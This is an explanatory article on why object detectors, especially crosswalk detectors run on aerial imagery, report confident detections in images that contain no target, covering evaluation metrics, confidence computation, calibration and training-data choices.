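# High-confidence detections in images that contain no target object

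## What it means for a detector to flag a scene with no target in it

An object detector is a program that learns from labelled examples to find objects of a given kind in an image and mark where they are. It gives each object it reports a confidence score between 0 and 1. Map-makers use detectors to find striped crosswalks (zebra crossings) in aerial photographs of whole cities. If they sort the results by confidence, most of the images at the top contain a crosswalk, but a few contain none. In those few, the detector has marked a row of shadows across a road, or the hatched paint beside a parking bay, and scored it as high as a real crosswalk.

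A false detection, or false positive, is a report of a target that is not there. False detections can outnumber correct ones. In *Where (not) to Cross the Street*, van Oorschot, Michailidis and colleagues (2024) used Tile2Net, a program trained on North American aerial images, to find crosswalks in the Amsterdam district of Venserpolder. It outlined 70, of which 24 matched the volunteer records that served as the reference. Gaps in those records could explain some of the other 46. But when the researchers checked each outline against laser scans of the road paint, the check removed all 46 and only one of the 24 matches.

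A false detection with high confidence is harder to remove, because the simplest way to clean up a detector's output is to discard low-scoring detections. *Automated GIS-Based Framework for Detecting Crosswalk Changes from Bi-Temporal High-Resolution Aerial Images* (2024) describes a script that deletes detections that both score below 50 out of 100 and fail a 90-foot distance test. A striped shadow detected as a crosswalk with a score of 95 would not be deleted. The researchers also inspected the extracted crosswalks by eye.

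### How one image passes through a detector

An aerial photograph might show a car park where a steel railing casts even stripes of shadow across the asphalt, with no crosswalk in the frame.

A classifier labels a whole image according to whether it contains a crosswalk. The one in *Deep Learning Based Large-Scale Automatic Satellite Crosswalk Classification* (Berriel, Lopes and colleagues, 2017), for example, sorts satellite images of about 22 by 25 metres of ground into those with a crosswalk and those without. A detector locates the crosswalks and returns a box and a confidence for each one. It therefore has many more chances to go wrong on an image with no crosswalk, since any region can produce a false box.

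The detector first generates candidate boxes and scores them. Older detectors slid a rectangular window over the image at many positions and sizes and classified the contents each time. Newer ones, such as the YOLO family on which *CrosswalkNet* (2025) builds its crosswalk detector, predict boxes and class scores for the whole image in one pass. Most candidates in the car park lie on plain asphalt or on cars and score close to zero, but several lie over the striped shadow and score high.

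These boxes cover nearly the same patch, each shifted by a few pixels, so the next step removes duplicates. The usual method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes others that overlap it heavily. It compares boxes only with one another, so in the car park it still leaves the highest-confidence false box over the shadow.

The operator then discards any detection whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. If the remaining box has a confidence of 0.93, it passes a threshold of 0.5 and even a strict one of 0.9. The detector then outputs coordinates for a crosswalk in the middle of a car park that has no crosswalk.

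Some systems check detections with a second model before adding them to a map. In *Autonomously Mapping Zebra Crossings (OpenStreetMap)*, Monicz (2024) used a small YOLO model to propose regions in Polish aerial photographs and a separate classifier to check whether each region had a crossing at its centre. He then raised the confidence threshold until at most 0.2% of the accepted crossings would be false, a limit he had agreed with local volunteers. With this setup, a shadow would be accepted only if both models mistook it for a crossing. The two checks are not fully independent, though, because both models analyse the same stripes in the same photograph.

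A confidence of 0.93 can be read as a 93% chance of being right only if someone has checked that about 93% of detections with that score turn out to be correct. Nearmap, a company that sells aerial imagery and data derived from it, labels the confidence field in its product a "0-1 Probability Distribution", but a score is not a probability just because it lies between 0 and 1.

### Precision, recall and average precision

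Suppose a set of photographs contains 16 real crosswalks, and a detector returns 10 detections above the threshold, 8 of them right. Precision is the share of detections that are right, which here is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Recall is the share of real targets found, which is 8 out of 16, or 0.5. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. In Venserpolder, recall was a respectable 0.75 (24 of the 32 crosswalks on record), but precision was only about 0.34 (24 out of 70), so a report that gave only recall would have left out that about two thirds of the detections were wrong.

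Counting a detector's errors requires a rule for which detections are correct. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, set out the rule that many later tests adopted. A detection is correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover together, exceeds 0.5. Five boxes on one object count as one correct detection and four false ones.

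The same paper defines average precision (AP), which sums up a detector's performance over all thresholds. Rank the detections by confidence and work down the list, computing precision and recall at each step. Then take eleven levels of recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and for each level r find p(r), the highest precision the detector reaches at a recall of r or more. AP is the mean of the eleven values:

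AP = (1/11) × [p(0) + p(0.1) + … + p(1)]

In the small example, AP depends on where the two false detections rank. If they come last, precision is 1 until the detector has found half of the crosswalks. So p(r) is 1 at the six levels from 0 to 0.5 and 0 at the other five, which gives an AP of 6/11, or 0.55. If the two false detections are the most confident, precision starts at 0 and rises to 0.8 by the end of the list. Then p(r) is 0.8 at the same six levels, and AP falls to 0.44. Precision and recall for the full list are the same in both cases.

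AP penalises confident errors, but this version reduces the penalty. In the second case the top two detections are both wrong, but p(0) is still 0.8 because the formula takes the best precision from further down the list. Everingham and colleagues chose this formula to smooth out small wiggles in the curve. A decent AP therefore doesn't guarantee that the first few detections are correct.

The choice of test images matters at least as much. For the 2007 edition of the challenge, annotators discarded photographs that contained none of the twenty classes. Only 322 of the 4,952 test images had a cat, so a cat detector was still tested on many photographs without one, but each of those contained a dog, a car, a person or another listed object. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors without that restriction. It added 3,772 photographs to the 5,000 validation images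 of COCO, a standard collection with 80 object classes, and none of the added photographs contained any of the 80. For one strong detector, YOLOv9-E, AP at the 50% overlap rule fell from 72.8 to 65.7 on a scale of 100. The added photographs had no targets to miss, so the whole drop comes from false detections.

### Look-alikes, context cues and unrelated scenes

An absent-target image contains no instance of the target, so every detection in it is wrong and can be identified as an error without measuring box overlap. When a target such as a crosswalk is present, a false detection may be a badly placed box or a duplicate, and *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) warns against reading every false positive as a response to an unfamiliar object. Absent-target images still vary a good deal in what they contain.

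Look-alikes share the target's visible pattern. *OmniAcc* (2025), which describes an accessibility assistant built on generative AI, includes a checklist of things the system should not mistake for crosswalks: lane dividers, stop lines, shadows, worn road surface, and the markings around traffic islands. According to the checklist, shadows and wear tend to be less regular than paint. That helps rule out the shadow of a tree, but it helps much less with the shadow of a railing, which has a regular pattern. A developer's blog post, *Detecting Objects from Aerial Images (2)* (2025), shows the same problem in a solar panel detector that flags parking spaces, railway lines and roof windows, all of them repeated rectangles or parallel lines.

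Sharper images do not necessarily prevent these false detections. Karatzaferis, in *Crosswalk detection*, tested a crosswalk detector on sharper aerial images than those in its training set. The detector found some additional crosswalks, but false positives rose dramatically, apparently because straight lines in the background were clearer. Keeping only the detections near a road removes many of these errors, but not those caused by shadows on the road itself.

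Context cues are things that often appear near the target. A junction without a crosswalk has kerbs, corners, a stop line and perhaps a waiting pedestrian, and a detector that has learned to associate these with crosswalks may report one there. Berriel and colleagues took their images without crosswalks from along roads too, so that a detector could not rely on the presence of a road alone. Junctions are harder to control for because crosswalks tend to be there.

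Unrelated scenes, such as a kitchen or a forest, have neither the pattern nor the usual surroundings. Detectors often return nothing on such images. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a critique of the standard tests for unfamiliar objects, found that in one test set up to 59% of the images produced no detection above the threshold. Liu and colleagues deliberately collected harder photographs. They dropped categories that drew few or no false boxes from one detector, and kept only images where that detector's confidence exceeded 0.3. Other detectors also failed on these photographs, so the weakness is shared, but the collection can't be used to estimate how often a random photograph would cause an error. It also shows how loose the category is. Koalas, sea lions and dugongs were all detected as bears, and even a dugong has an outline similar to a bear's.

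### What "out-of-distribution" can mean

Researchers often call a troublesome image out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it differs from the detector's training data. The term is not very useful unless they also say how the image differs.

An image may be new to a detector because it contains a new kind of object. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) shows a detector trained without sheep that labelled three sheep as cows and horses, with confidences of 98%, 93% and 90%. An image may also be new because of its style. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) tests a person detector on cartoons, sketches, paintings, tattoos and photographs taken in rain or fog, where the target is still a person but looks different.

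Miller and colleagues divide object classes into three groups. "Known" classes are labelled in the training data. "Known unknown" classes appear in the training images without labels, so the detector learns to ignore them. "Unknown unknown" classes do not appear in the training images at all. Miller and colleagues use the term "open-set error" only for errors involving this last group, and they classify a detection on familiar background as a closed-set error.

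By that test, a striped shadow is often not novel. Street and aerial images are full of shadows, and *CrosswalkNet* lists those cast by buildings among the difficulties in its Massachusetts imagery. A detector that reports a shadow as a crosswalk may have been trained on thousands of shadows and still have misplaced the boundary between shadow and paint. Evenly spaced stripes may well be rare in a given detector's training images even if shadows are common, but only looking through those images can settle this. Theisssue matters in practice because a safeguard that looks for unfamiliar input can't be expected to flag a familiar shadow.

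Published tests have also blurred these distinctions. *FindMeIfYouCan* found that images in standard out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets contained objects from classes the detector was trained on, although these sets are supposed to contain none.

### The chalk crosswalk and the definition of the target

Whether a scene contains no crosswalk depends on what the label "crosswalk" covers as well as on what the photograph shows. In May 2025 a resident of Charlottesville, Virginia, spray-chalked a crosswalk at an intersection he considered dangerous. C-VILLE Weekly's *The right (of) way?* reports that he and others had been asking the city for a marked crossing there since the previous autumn. WBRC's *Man faces charges for drawing chalk crosswalk at intersection* (2025) reports that the city could not remove the chalk and covered it with black paint, and that the man faced a misdemeanour charge.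 In an email to the city manager, he had asked officials to "replace it with a real one".

No known study counts chalk drawings among detector errors, so this case is only an illustration. If an aerial camera had passed over before the black paint went down, a detector might have reported a crosswalk with high confidence. That detection would be correct if the label means "stripes across a road where people walk", but false if it means "a marking that the road authority put there", even though the image might contain no sign of the error.

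A legal definition gives a third answer. The chalk had no official force, but there could still have been a legal crosswalk there. The engineering firm Kittelson explains in *Why crosswalk design matters* that the traffic laws of many US states recognise a crosswalk wherever a junction links the sidewalks on the two sides of a street, even if nothing is painted there. By that definition, the unmarked junction in the previous examples may also be a crosswalk, and a detector that learned to recognize only stripes would miss it.

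Datasets differ on whether a picture of an object counts as the object. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a large public collection in which annotators draw boxes around cartoons, drawings and statues of objects and mark them "Depiction"; 5.45% of the boxes in its training set carry that mark. Under other annotation rules, a picture of an object counts only if it is photorealistic. A full-size chalk crosswalk fits neither rule comfortably, because it is a drawing of a crosswalk that pedestrians can also use as one. Whether it should count depends on what the detector is for. A map of official crossings should leave it out, but a city looking for crosswalks painted by residents would count it as a hit.

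## How a detector computes high confidence without a target object

A crosswalk detector can give a row of railing shadows in a car park a confidence of 0.93. It calculates that number from the patterns in one part of the image, and no step in the calculation checks whether there is a crosswalk on the ground.

### From features to confidence

For each candidate box, the detector's neural network computes a list of numbers called features. Each feature measures how strongly the image shows some pattern that proved useful in training, which for a crosswalk detector might be a set of parallel light and dark bars. The network multiplies every feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The total is the logit, a score with no upper or lower limit. A function called the sigmoid converts the logit z into a confidence between 0 and 1:

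σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, 2.6 gives 0.93 and 5 gives 0.993. The railing shadows therefore need a logit of only 2.6 to reach 0.93. Because the logit sums the contributions of different features, very strong stripes can make up for the absence of a kerb, a junction or even a road.

Some detectors compute a logit for each of several classes and convert them together, using a function called softmax. With K classes, the confidence for class k is

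p(k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose the logits are 5 for crosswalk, 1 for stop line and 0 for parking bay. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the crosswalk's share is 148.4 out of 152.1, or 0.976. If the added constants are zero, doubling every feature doubles the logits to 10, 2 and 0, and the confidence rises to 0.9996. If these confidences are read as probabilities, the chance of error falls from 1 in 41 to about 1 in 2,600, even though the features keep the same proportions and nothing in the image looks more like a crosswalk.

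Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite earlier findings that unfamiliar images often produce abnormally large features in image classifiers. They trace part of this problem to backgrounds. Photographs of birds and butterflies tend to include branches and flowers, so a classifier that has learned to respond to the foliage may be overconfident about a natural scene with no bird in it. Ye and colleagues trained the classifier further to keep features small in the parts of training images that gave little support to the correct label. The features of unfamiliar images also shrank, and the classifier became better at telling them from familiar ones. The study used classifiers of whole images, but a crosswalk detector may have a similar problem because it also learns from images full of asphalt and kerbs.

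### Why the probability has to go somewhere

Softmax confidences always add up to 1, and only the differences between logits affect them. Logits of −5, −9 and −10 give the crosswalk a confidence of 0.976, just as 5, 1 and 0 did, even though all three are strongly negative. If the only classes are crosswalk, stop line and parking bay, softmax divides all the probability among those three, even for a photograph of a kitchen. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) notes that softmax "by construction cannot return none of the known classes". A threshold can still reject the kitchen, but only if the probability is spread fairly evenly across the classes.

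Detectors commonly avoid this problem in one of two ways. Some apply a separate sigmoid to each class, so the confidences don't have to add up to 1. A crosswalk logit of −5 then gives a confidence of 0.007, whatever the other logits are. Others keep softmax and add a background class, meaning "none of these". Adding a background class with a logit of 7 to the first example lowers the crosswalk's confidence from 0.976 to 0.12.

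Both methods can give an unfamiliar image a low score, but neither guarantees it. The background logit is another weighted sum of features, whose weights the network learned from the backgrounds in its training images. If the railing shadows produce a background logit of 0 instead of 7, the crosswalk's confidence is still 0.97. A sigmoid has the same weakness because it gives a low score only if the shadows produce a low crosswalk logit.

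Training on background does help. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) point out that detectors train on far more boxes without an object than with one, sometimes about a thousand times as many. They argue that this keeps detectors from becoming drastically overconfident on unseen data. To test how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images, they averaged the uncertainty (1 minus the confidence) of the three most confident detections in each image. The score was how often a randomly chosen image with none of the known objects had a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen image with some, so guessing would score 50%. Four detectors scored between 99.4% and 99.8% when the unfamiliar images were close-ups of house numbers, but only 83.7% to 85.7% when they were everyday photographs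 of other objects. A striped shadow on asphalt is more like the everyday photographs, since it comes from the same kind of scene as the target.

Ordinary test scores can hide this difference. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) note in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that evaluations on the main detection datasets test extensively for false positives but do not report performance on known and unknown objects separately.

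### Fooling images

The best-known early demonstration of high confidence without a target used computer-generated images. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) tested two image classifiers: AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs to recognize 1,000 classes, and LeNet, trained to read handwritten digits. A program made random changes to images and ran the classifier on each result. Whenever an image got a higher confidence for some class than any earlier image, the program kept it as the best image for that class and altered it further.

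The researchers ran the search in two ways. In the first, the program changed pixels individually, which produced images like television static. LeNet soon classified such images as digits with 99.99% confidence. The method was less effective on AlexNet. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across its classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had images that scored at least 99%. In the second, the program evolved small networks that generated whole patterns, often symmetrical or repetitive. These raised AlexNet's median confidence to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, and people still could not recognise most of the images.

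Many of the patterns contained a detail typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but not the object itself. The detail was often repeated many times, and erasing some of the copies slightly lowered the confidence in many cases. Repeated bars may similarly raise a detector's confidence that an image contains a crosswalk, since crosswalks consist of repeated bars.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had learned only what separates one class from another. Such a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, and the region it assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the region real photographs of baseballs occupy. An image deep inside the assigned region can score high without looking like any of those photographs.

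Some fooling images also fooled other networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the top label for about 64% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident on only about 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on the label for only around a fifth. Even when the scores of three networks were averaged, the search found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

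Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images, retrained the classifier on it and ran the search again. For AlexNet, which classifies photographs, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining didn't help LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds. They suspect that the patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. If so, retraining works best on false targets that look least like the real ones, and it may help less with striped shadows.

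Bendale and Boult later argued in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that these errors occur because a network must choose from a closed set of classes, and that recognition systems need a way to reject an image. None of this work shows how often ordinary photographs cause such errors, because the search kept only the highest-scoring images.

### The ReLU theorem and its limits

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of classifiers cannot avoid high confidence on some inputs. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, or from a variant called leaky ReLU. It applies to most common layer types, including convolutional layers, provided that softmax produces the confidence.

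A network of this kind divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logits follow a simple formula:

f(x) = Vx + a

Here x is the list of pixel values, V is a table of weights with one row for each class, and a is a list of constants. The theorem assumes that no region has two identical rows in V. Hein and colleagues expect almost any normally trained network to meet this condition. If all the values of almost any input x are multiplied by a number α, the confidence in one of the classes approaches 1 as α grows.

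The proof follows a straight line outwards from zero, which continues the earlier doubling of features indefinitely. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never enter it again. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α increases. The class with the highest rate eventually has the largest logit, and its lead over the others keeps growing. Softmax turns that growing lead into growing confidence. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73 and a lead of 7 gives 0.999.

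Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by a fixed number, doesn't prevent this, because a larger α cancels out the division. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a design that can prevent it by adding a specially constructed extra class, whose confidence comes to dominate that of the original classes as the input moves away from the training data.

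The theorem does not determine which class gets the high confidence, so a detector with a background class could assign it to background, which would be harmless. As stated, the theorem also does not cover networks that use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, as many YOLO models do. Real images fall outside it too because their pixel values are bounded, but this bound does not make high confidence rare. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until classifiers were 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. For ordinary classifiers trained on four datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still scored above 95% confidence.

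A striped shadow is not far from the training data in this sense. Its pixel values are ordinary, and the asphalt around it looks like the asphalt in the training images, so the theorem can't explain its score. In another, more relevant experiment, Hein and colleagues trained one classifier normally on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained another to have low confidence on noise, including noise adjusted to raise the classifier's confidence. The table gives the average confidence in the top class.

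| Images tested | Normal training | Training with adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar classes) | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 other classes) | 0.764 | 0.764 |

With ten classes, 0.100 is the lowest possible average, so the new training solved the problem for random noise. It also helped a lot with house numbers. But it made no difference to photographs that resembled the training data, as a crosswalk detector's look-alikes do.

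### The best of 8,400 boxes

A detector repeats the confidence calculation thousands of times for each image. YOLOv8, for example, usually takes an image of 640 by 640 pixels and covers it with three grids, which have 80, 40 and 20 cells along each side. It scores one candidate box per cell, which makes 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 candidates. Suppose that on an image without a crosswalk each of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. If the boxes were independent, the chance of at least one false detection would be

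1 − (1 − 0.00001)^8400 ≈ 0.081

or about 8%. A tiny error rate per box would put false crosswalks in about 8,000 of every 100,000 empty images.

The boxes are not independent, because neighbouring ones cover many of the same pixels. If one box scores high on the railing shadows, the boxes around it probably will too. Suppose boxes pass or fail the threshold together in groups of ten. There are then only 840 separate chances of an error, and the share of empty images with a false detection drops to about 0.8%. The average number of boxes above the threshold is still 0.084 per image, but they are concentrated in fewer images. The true share could be anywhere from 0.001% to 8.4%, depending on how strongly the boxes' scores are correlated. To measure it, a developer has to run the detector on whole images without crosswalks and count how many it flags.

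Taking the best of many boxes also affects the confidence that the user sees. Suppose three overlapping boxes on the shadows score 0.82, 0.88 and 0.93. Non-maximum suppression keeps only the box that scored 0.93. If the scores differ mainly because of small shifts in position, the reported score is the highest partly by chance. This may partly explain why, in *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), the detector Faster R-CNN was underconfident about object classes such as giraffes and elephants before the final processing steps but overconfident after them.

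### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). It sorts detections into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its precision:

D-ECE = sum over bins of (share of detections in the bin) × |average confidence − precision|

Suppose 60 of 100 detections have an average confidence of 0.95 and 54 of them are right, a precision of 0.90. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 20 are right, a precision of 0.50. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, which researchers often multiply by 100 and report as 7.

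D-ECE ignores how well a box fits once it has the minimum overlap needed to count as correct. Oksuz and colleagues proposed a localisation-aware error (LaECE), which replaces precision with precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes. A bin with a confidence of 0.90 and a precision of 0.90 has no error under D-ECE. If its correct boxes overlap the true ones by 0.80 on average, its error under LaECE is 0.90 − (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.18. LaECE is averaged over classes so that common ones do not dominate. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues later dropped the minimum overlap in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*. In their version, LaECE0, the confidence should equal the expected overlap.

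These measures depend on which detections the researchers include. Oksuz and colleagues added meaningless one-pixel boxes with a confidence of 0 to a detector's output. LaECE improved, because a box that is certainly wrong and has a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated. This matters because some detectors return many useless boxes. ATSS, for example, averaged 86.4 detections per image on photographs that averaged 7.3 objects. Oksuz and colleagues recommend discarding low-confidence detections before measuring calibration.

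#### Why calibration fails to carry over

Whether a detector is well calibrated depends on the images it is given. Suppose a crosswalk detector makes 1,000 detections on familiar images with a confidence of about 0.93, and 930 are right. It is well calibrated at that score. Its operator then adds a district full of car parks with railings, where the detector makes 500 more detections at the same confidence, all of them wrong. The detector has not changed, but only 930 of the 1,500 detections, or 62%, are now right. If no image in a test set contains a target, precision is zero in every bin, so D-ECE equals the average confidence of the detections.

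Developers can correct miscalibration after training by fitting a function that converts raw confidences into better ones. One such method, Platt scaling, works on the logit z:

calibrated confidence = σ(az + b)

Platt scaling replaces a detection's logit z with az + b before applying the sigmoid, with a and b fitted on labelled validation images. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a logit of 5 gives a confidence of 0.92 instead of 0.993. Isotonic regression fits a more flexible curve that never slopes downwards. Neither method can move a lower-scoring detection above a higher-scoring one of the same class. If a crosswalk detector scores railing shadows above a faded but real crosswalk, recalibration will not move the shadows below it.

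The correction can also fail on images from a different collection than the one it was fitted on. Kuzucu and colleagues tested the detector Deformable DETR on COCO, the collection it was trained on. Its D-ECE was 12.8 without correction and 1.3 after isotonic regression fitted on other COCO images. When they fitted the same kind of correction on Objects365, a different collection of everyday photographs, the D-ECE on COCO was 14.2, worse than with no correction.

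Oksuz and colleagues tested in the opposite direction, fitting corrections on COCO and measuring LaECE on photographs from Objects365. A linear correction reduced Faster R-CNN's error from 43.3 to 17.7. Deformable DETR barely changed, from 15.9 to 15.7, and ATSS got slightly worse, from 15.7 to 16.8. A correction fitted on familiar images can evidently reduce severe overconfidence on images from another dataset, but it helps much less if the detector was already reasonably well calibrated.

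More recent detectors need correction too. Kuzucu and colleagues measured 14 models, including some of the most accurate available to them, and found LaECE0 values from 10.6 to 34.4. Isotonic regression lowered all of them to between 6.7 and 8.9, but the test images came from the same collection as the images used to fit it. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors that move between settings, concludes that calibration often fails in a new setting and is hard to restore without labelled images from that setting. The review also describes methods that adapt a detector by training it on its own confident detections in new images as if they were correct labels, which can cause it to make more confident false detections.

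#### Detectors that can reject an image

Oksuz and colleagues also proposed a "self-aware" detector that can reject an image based on the average uncertainty of its three most confident detections. If it accepts the image, its confidences should be calibrated, and it should handle moderate blur, noise or fog. To set the rejection threshold, the researchers needed images without targets, so they blacked out every labelled object in validation photographs.

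The researchers tested the idea on two sets of 155,000 images each, many of which contained none of the objects the detector was trained to find. An overall score out of 100 combined correct rejection with accuracy and calibration on clear and degraded images. The best of four self-aware detectors for everyday objects scored 43.5, and the researchers advised extra care in using such models where safety matters. The method has a further weakness for crosswalks. It rejects an image when even the most confident detections are uncertain, so a shadow detected as a crosswalk with a score of 0.93 makes it more likely to accept the image.

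Work on driving suggests that a change in conditions does not always lead mainly to false detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws on Oksuz and colleagues' results for a Faster R-CNN trained on one set of road scenes and tested on another. At the chosen threshold, the detector's errors were mostly missed objects. However, such errors are impossible in images that contain no target object.

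## Which visual features crosswalk detectors learn, and from what training images

A railing shadow scores 0.93 because it has features that the detector's network learned to associate with crosswalks. A trained network spreads those features over millions of weights, so people can't identify them just by inspecting the weights. Some older, simpler detectors follow rules that a programmer wrote, and people can work out from those rules which shadows or road markings the detector would accept.

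### Rules written by hand

*Ego-Lane Analysis System (ELAS)* (Berriel, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that analyses video from a forward-facing car camera. Its crosswalk test needs no training. ELAS first warps each frame to show the road from above and keeps only areas brighter than their surroundings. It fills small holes in these areas, then trims their edges, which removes markings thinner than a crosswalk stripe. Next it looks for straight lines in a patch of road ahead of the car. If it finds none, it reports no crosswalk. Otherwise it rotates the patch to match the lines' most common angle.

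The last step tests whether the bars repeat. ELAS flattens the patch into a single row of numbers, with 1 for each column that contains any bright pixel and −1 for the rest. It then slides an inverted copy along the row, multiplies the numbers that overlap and adds up the products. Take the row

1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1

With no shift, every number is paired with its opposite and the total is −7. With a shift of one column, the six overlapping pairs all match, so the total is +6. ELAS adds the highest total from shifts to the left to the highest from shifts to the right, and reports a crosswalk if the sum is above zero. The sum here is 12, so it reports a crosswalk. A row of only 1s never gets a positive total.

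A row with only one bar can pass this test. For example, the row −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 passes because it reaches +3 at a shift of three columns in either direction. A single bar fails if it takes up a much smaller share of the row.

*Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (Sabouri Dodaran, Taheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule for a model car, also applied to a view from above. The car's program finds bright, roughly rectangular stripes and accepts them as a crosswalk only if they form a group with the same direction, similar areas and even spacing. The rule is meant to keep the car from stopping for the dashes of a lane line or a reflection on the floor. In one example frame, the program ignores an isolated marking.

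Neither rule requires the bright bars to be paint. The table gives predictions based on the two descriptions; nobody has tested these scenes.

| Scene | ELAS | Auriga |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow of a fence with boards as wide as crosswalk stripes | Passes, because the sunlit gaps count as bright bars | Passes |
| Shadow of a thin railing | Probably fails, because filling small holes closes the thin dark lines | Could pass, unless the program sets a minimum width |
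| Lines between parking bays | Probably fails, because the lines are too thin | Could pass, for the same reason |
| Hatching with bars of equal length | Passes | Passes |
| Hatching that narrows to a point | Passes, because the length of a bar makes no difference | Fails, because the areas differ |
| Staircase with pale treads and dark edges | Could pass if it lies in the search area | Could pass |

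A chalk crosswalk with the usual proportions would pass both rules. When a rule fails, a programmer can see which condition to tighten, but each new condition also makes the detector miss some real crosswalks. For example, Auriga requires the stripes to have similar areas, so it would reject a crosswalk if a parked car covered half of several stripes.

ELAS classified road signs and crosswalks with an average accuracy of 86.7%. That figure covers both, so it doesn't show how often the program reported a crosswalk that wasn't there. In one error, the program's label for a crosswalk with arrows painted in it switched back and forth between "crosswalk" and "unknown".

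### What trained detectors mistake for crosswalks

A trained detector has no written rules to inspect, so its errors are the first clue to the features it uses. For a 2022 master's thesis, Karatzaferis trained a YOLOv5 detector on Dutch aerial photographs. The detector produced many false detections on linear objects such as windows and solar panels. Karatzaferis attributes these to the training images, which showed large urban and suburban areas as well as roads, and such objects are common in those areas.

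The explanation is plausible but incomplete. During training, everything outside the labelled boxes normally counts as background, so the detector should have learned to ignore solar panels if its training images contained them. Perhaps there were too few, or they were too blurred to tell apart from stripes. The thesis suggests three remedies: keep only detections near a road, remove areas away from roads before running the detector, or add background images without crosswalks to the training set. Only the third would change what the detector learns. Karatzaferis applied the road filter, so the effect of more background images remains untested.

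The jump in false detections on sharper photographs also has more than one possible cause. Karatzaferis attributes it to crisper lines in the background, but sharper aerial images usually show the ground at a larger scale too. If a pixel covered 25 cm of ground in training and 8 cm in the new images, a 16 cm strip of window frame would now be two pixels wide, the same as a 50 cm crosswalk stripe in training. The detector might be responding to bars of a familiar pixel width, whether or not their edges are crisp. Shrinking the sharper images to the old scale and rerunning the detector would help distinguish the two explanations.

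Car parks cause similar trouble. *CrosswalkNet* (2025) notes that some of the markings there, which include no-parking hatching, lane dividers and arrows, look like crosswalks. It reports that its detector could tell them from real crosswalks, but the evidence is a set of sample images. These show that the detector can get such scenes right, but only a count over many car parks would show how often it does.

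In the same work, annotators labelled both striped crosswalks and crosswalks marked only by two parallel lines across the road, which are common in Massachusetts. A detector trained on both has to accept a pair of lines without repeated bars, which introduces new look-alikes, such as two stop lines or the edges of a resurfaced trench.

Some projects avoid many look-alikes by limiting where they search. *OSMDeepOD* (Kurath, Das Gupta and Keller, 2017) presents a method for finding objects of a chosen class in aerial photographs. It uses a retrained version of Inception V3, an existing image classifier, to look for crosswalks along streets. Several state inventories in the United States filter by road in a similar way. These searches leave out most roofs, so users won't find out whether the classifier would mistake a solar panel for a crosswalk.

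### What labels from a map leave out

A network needs thousands of labelled images, and labelling by hand is slow. In their 2017 satellite study, Berriel and colleagues took the labels from OpenStreetMap, a world map made by volunteers. Their program downloaded an image centred on each mapped crossing and labelled it "crosswalk". For images without a crosswalk, it requested driving routes between the crossings and picked points along them about 16 metres apart. It dropped points within roughly 33 metres of a mapped crossing, since a crosswalk might be in view, and points more than about 67 metres away, where volunteers might have left crossings off the map. The remaining points gave 171,721 "no crosswalk" images, compared with 74,047 images with crosswalks.

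As a result, nearly all the counterexamples come from short stretches of road between crossings. These images show plenty of asphalt, cars, kerbs and lane lines, but roofs, staircases and car parks appear only if they fall inside a frame of 22 by 25 metres.

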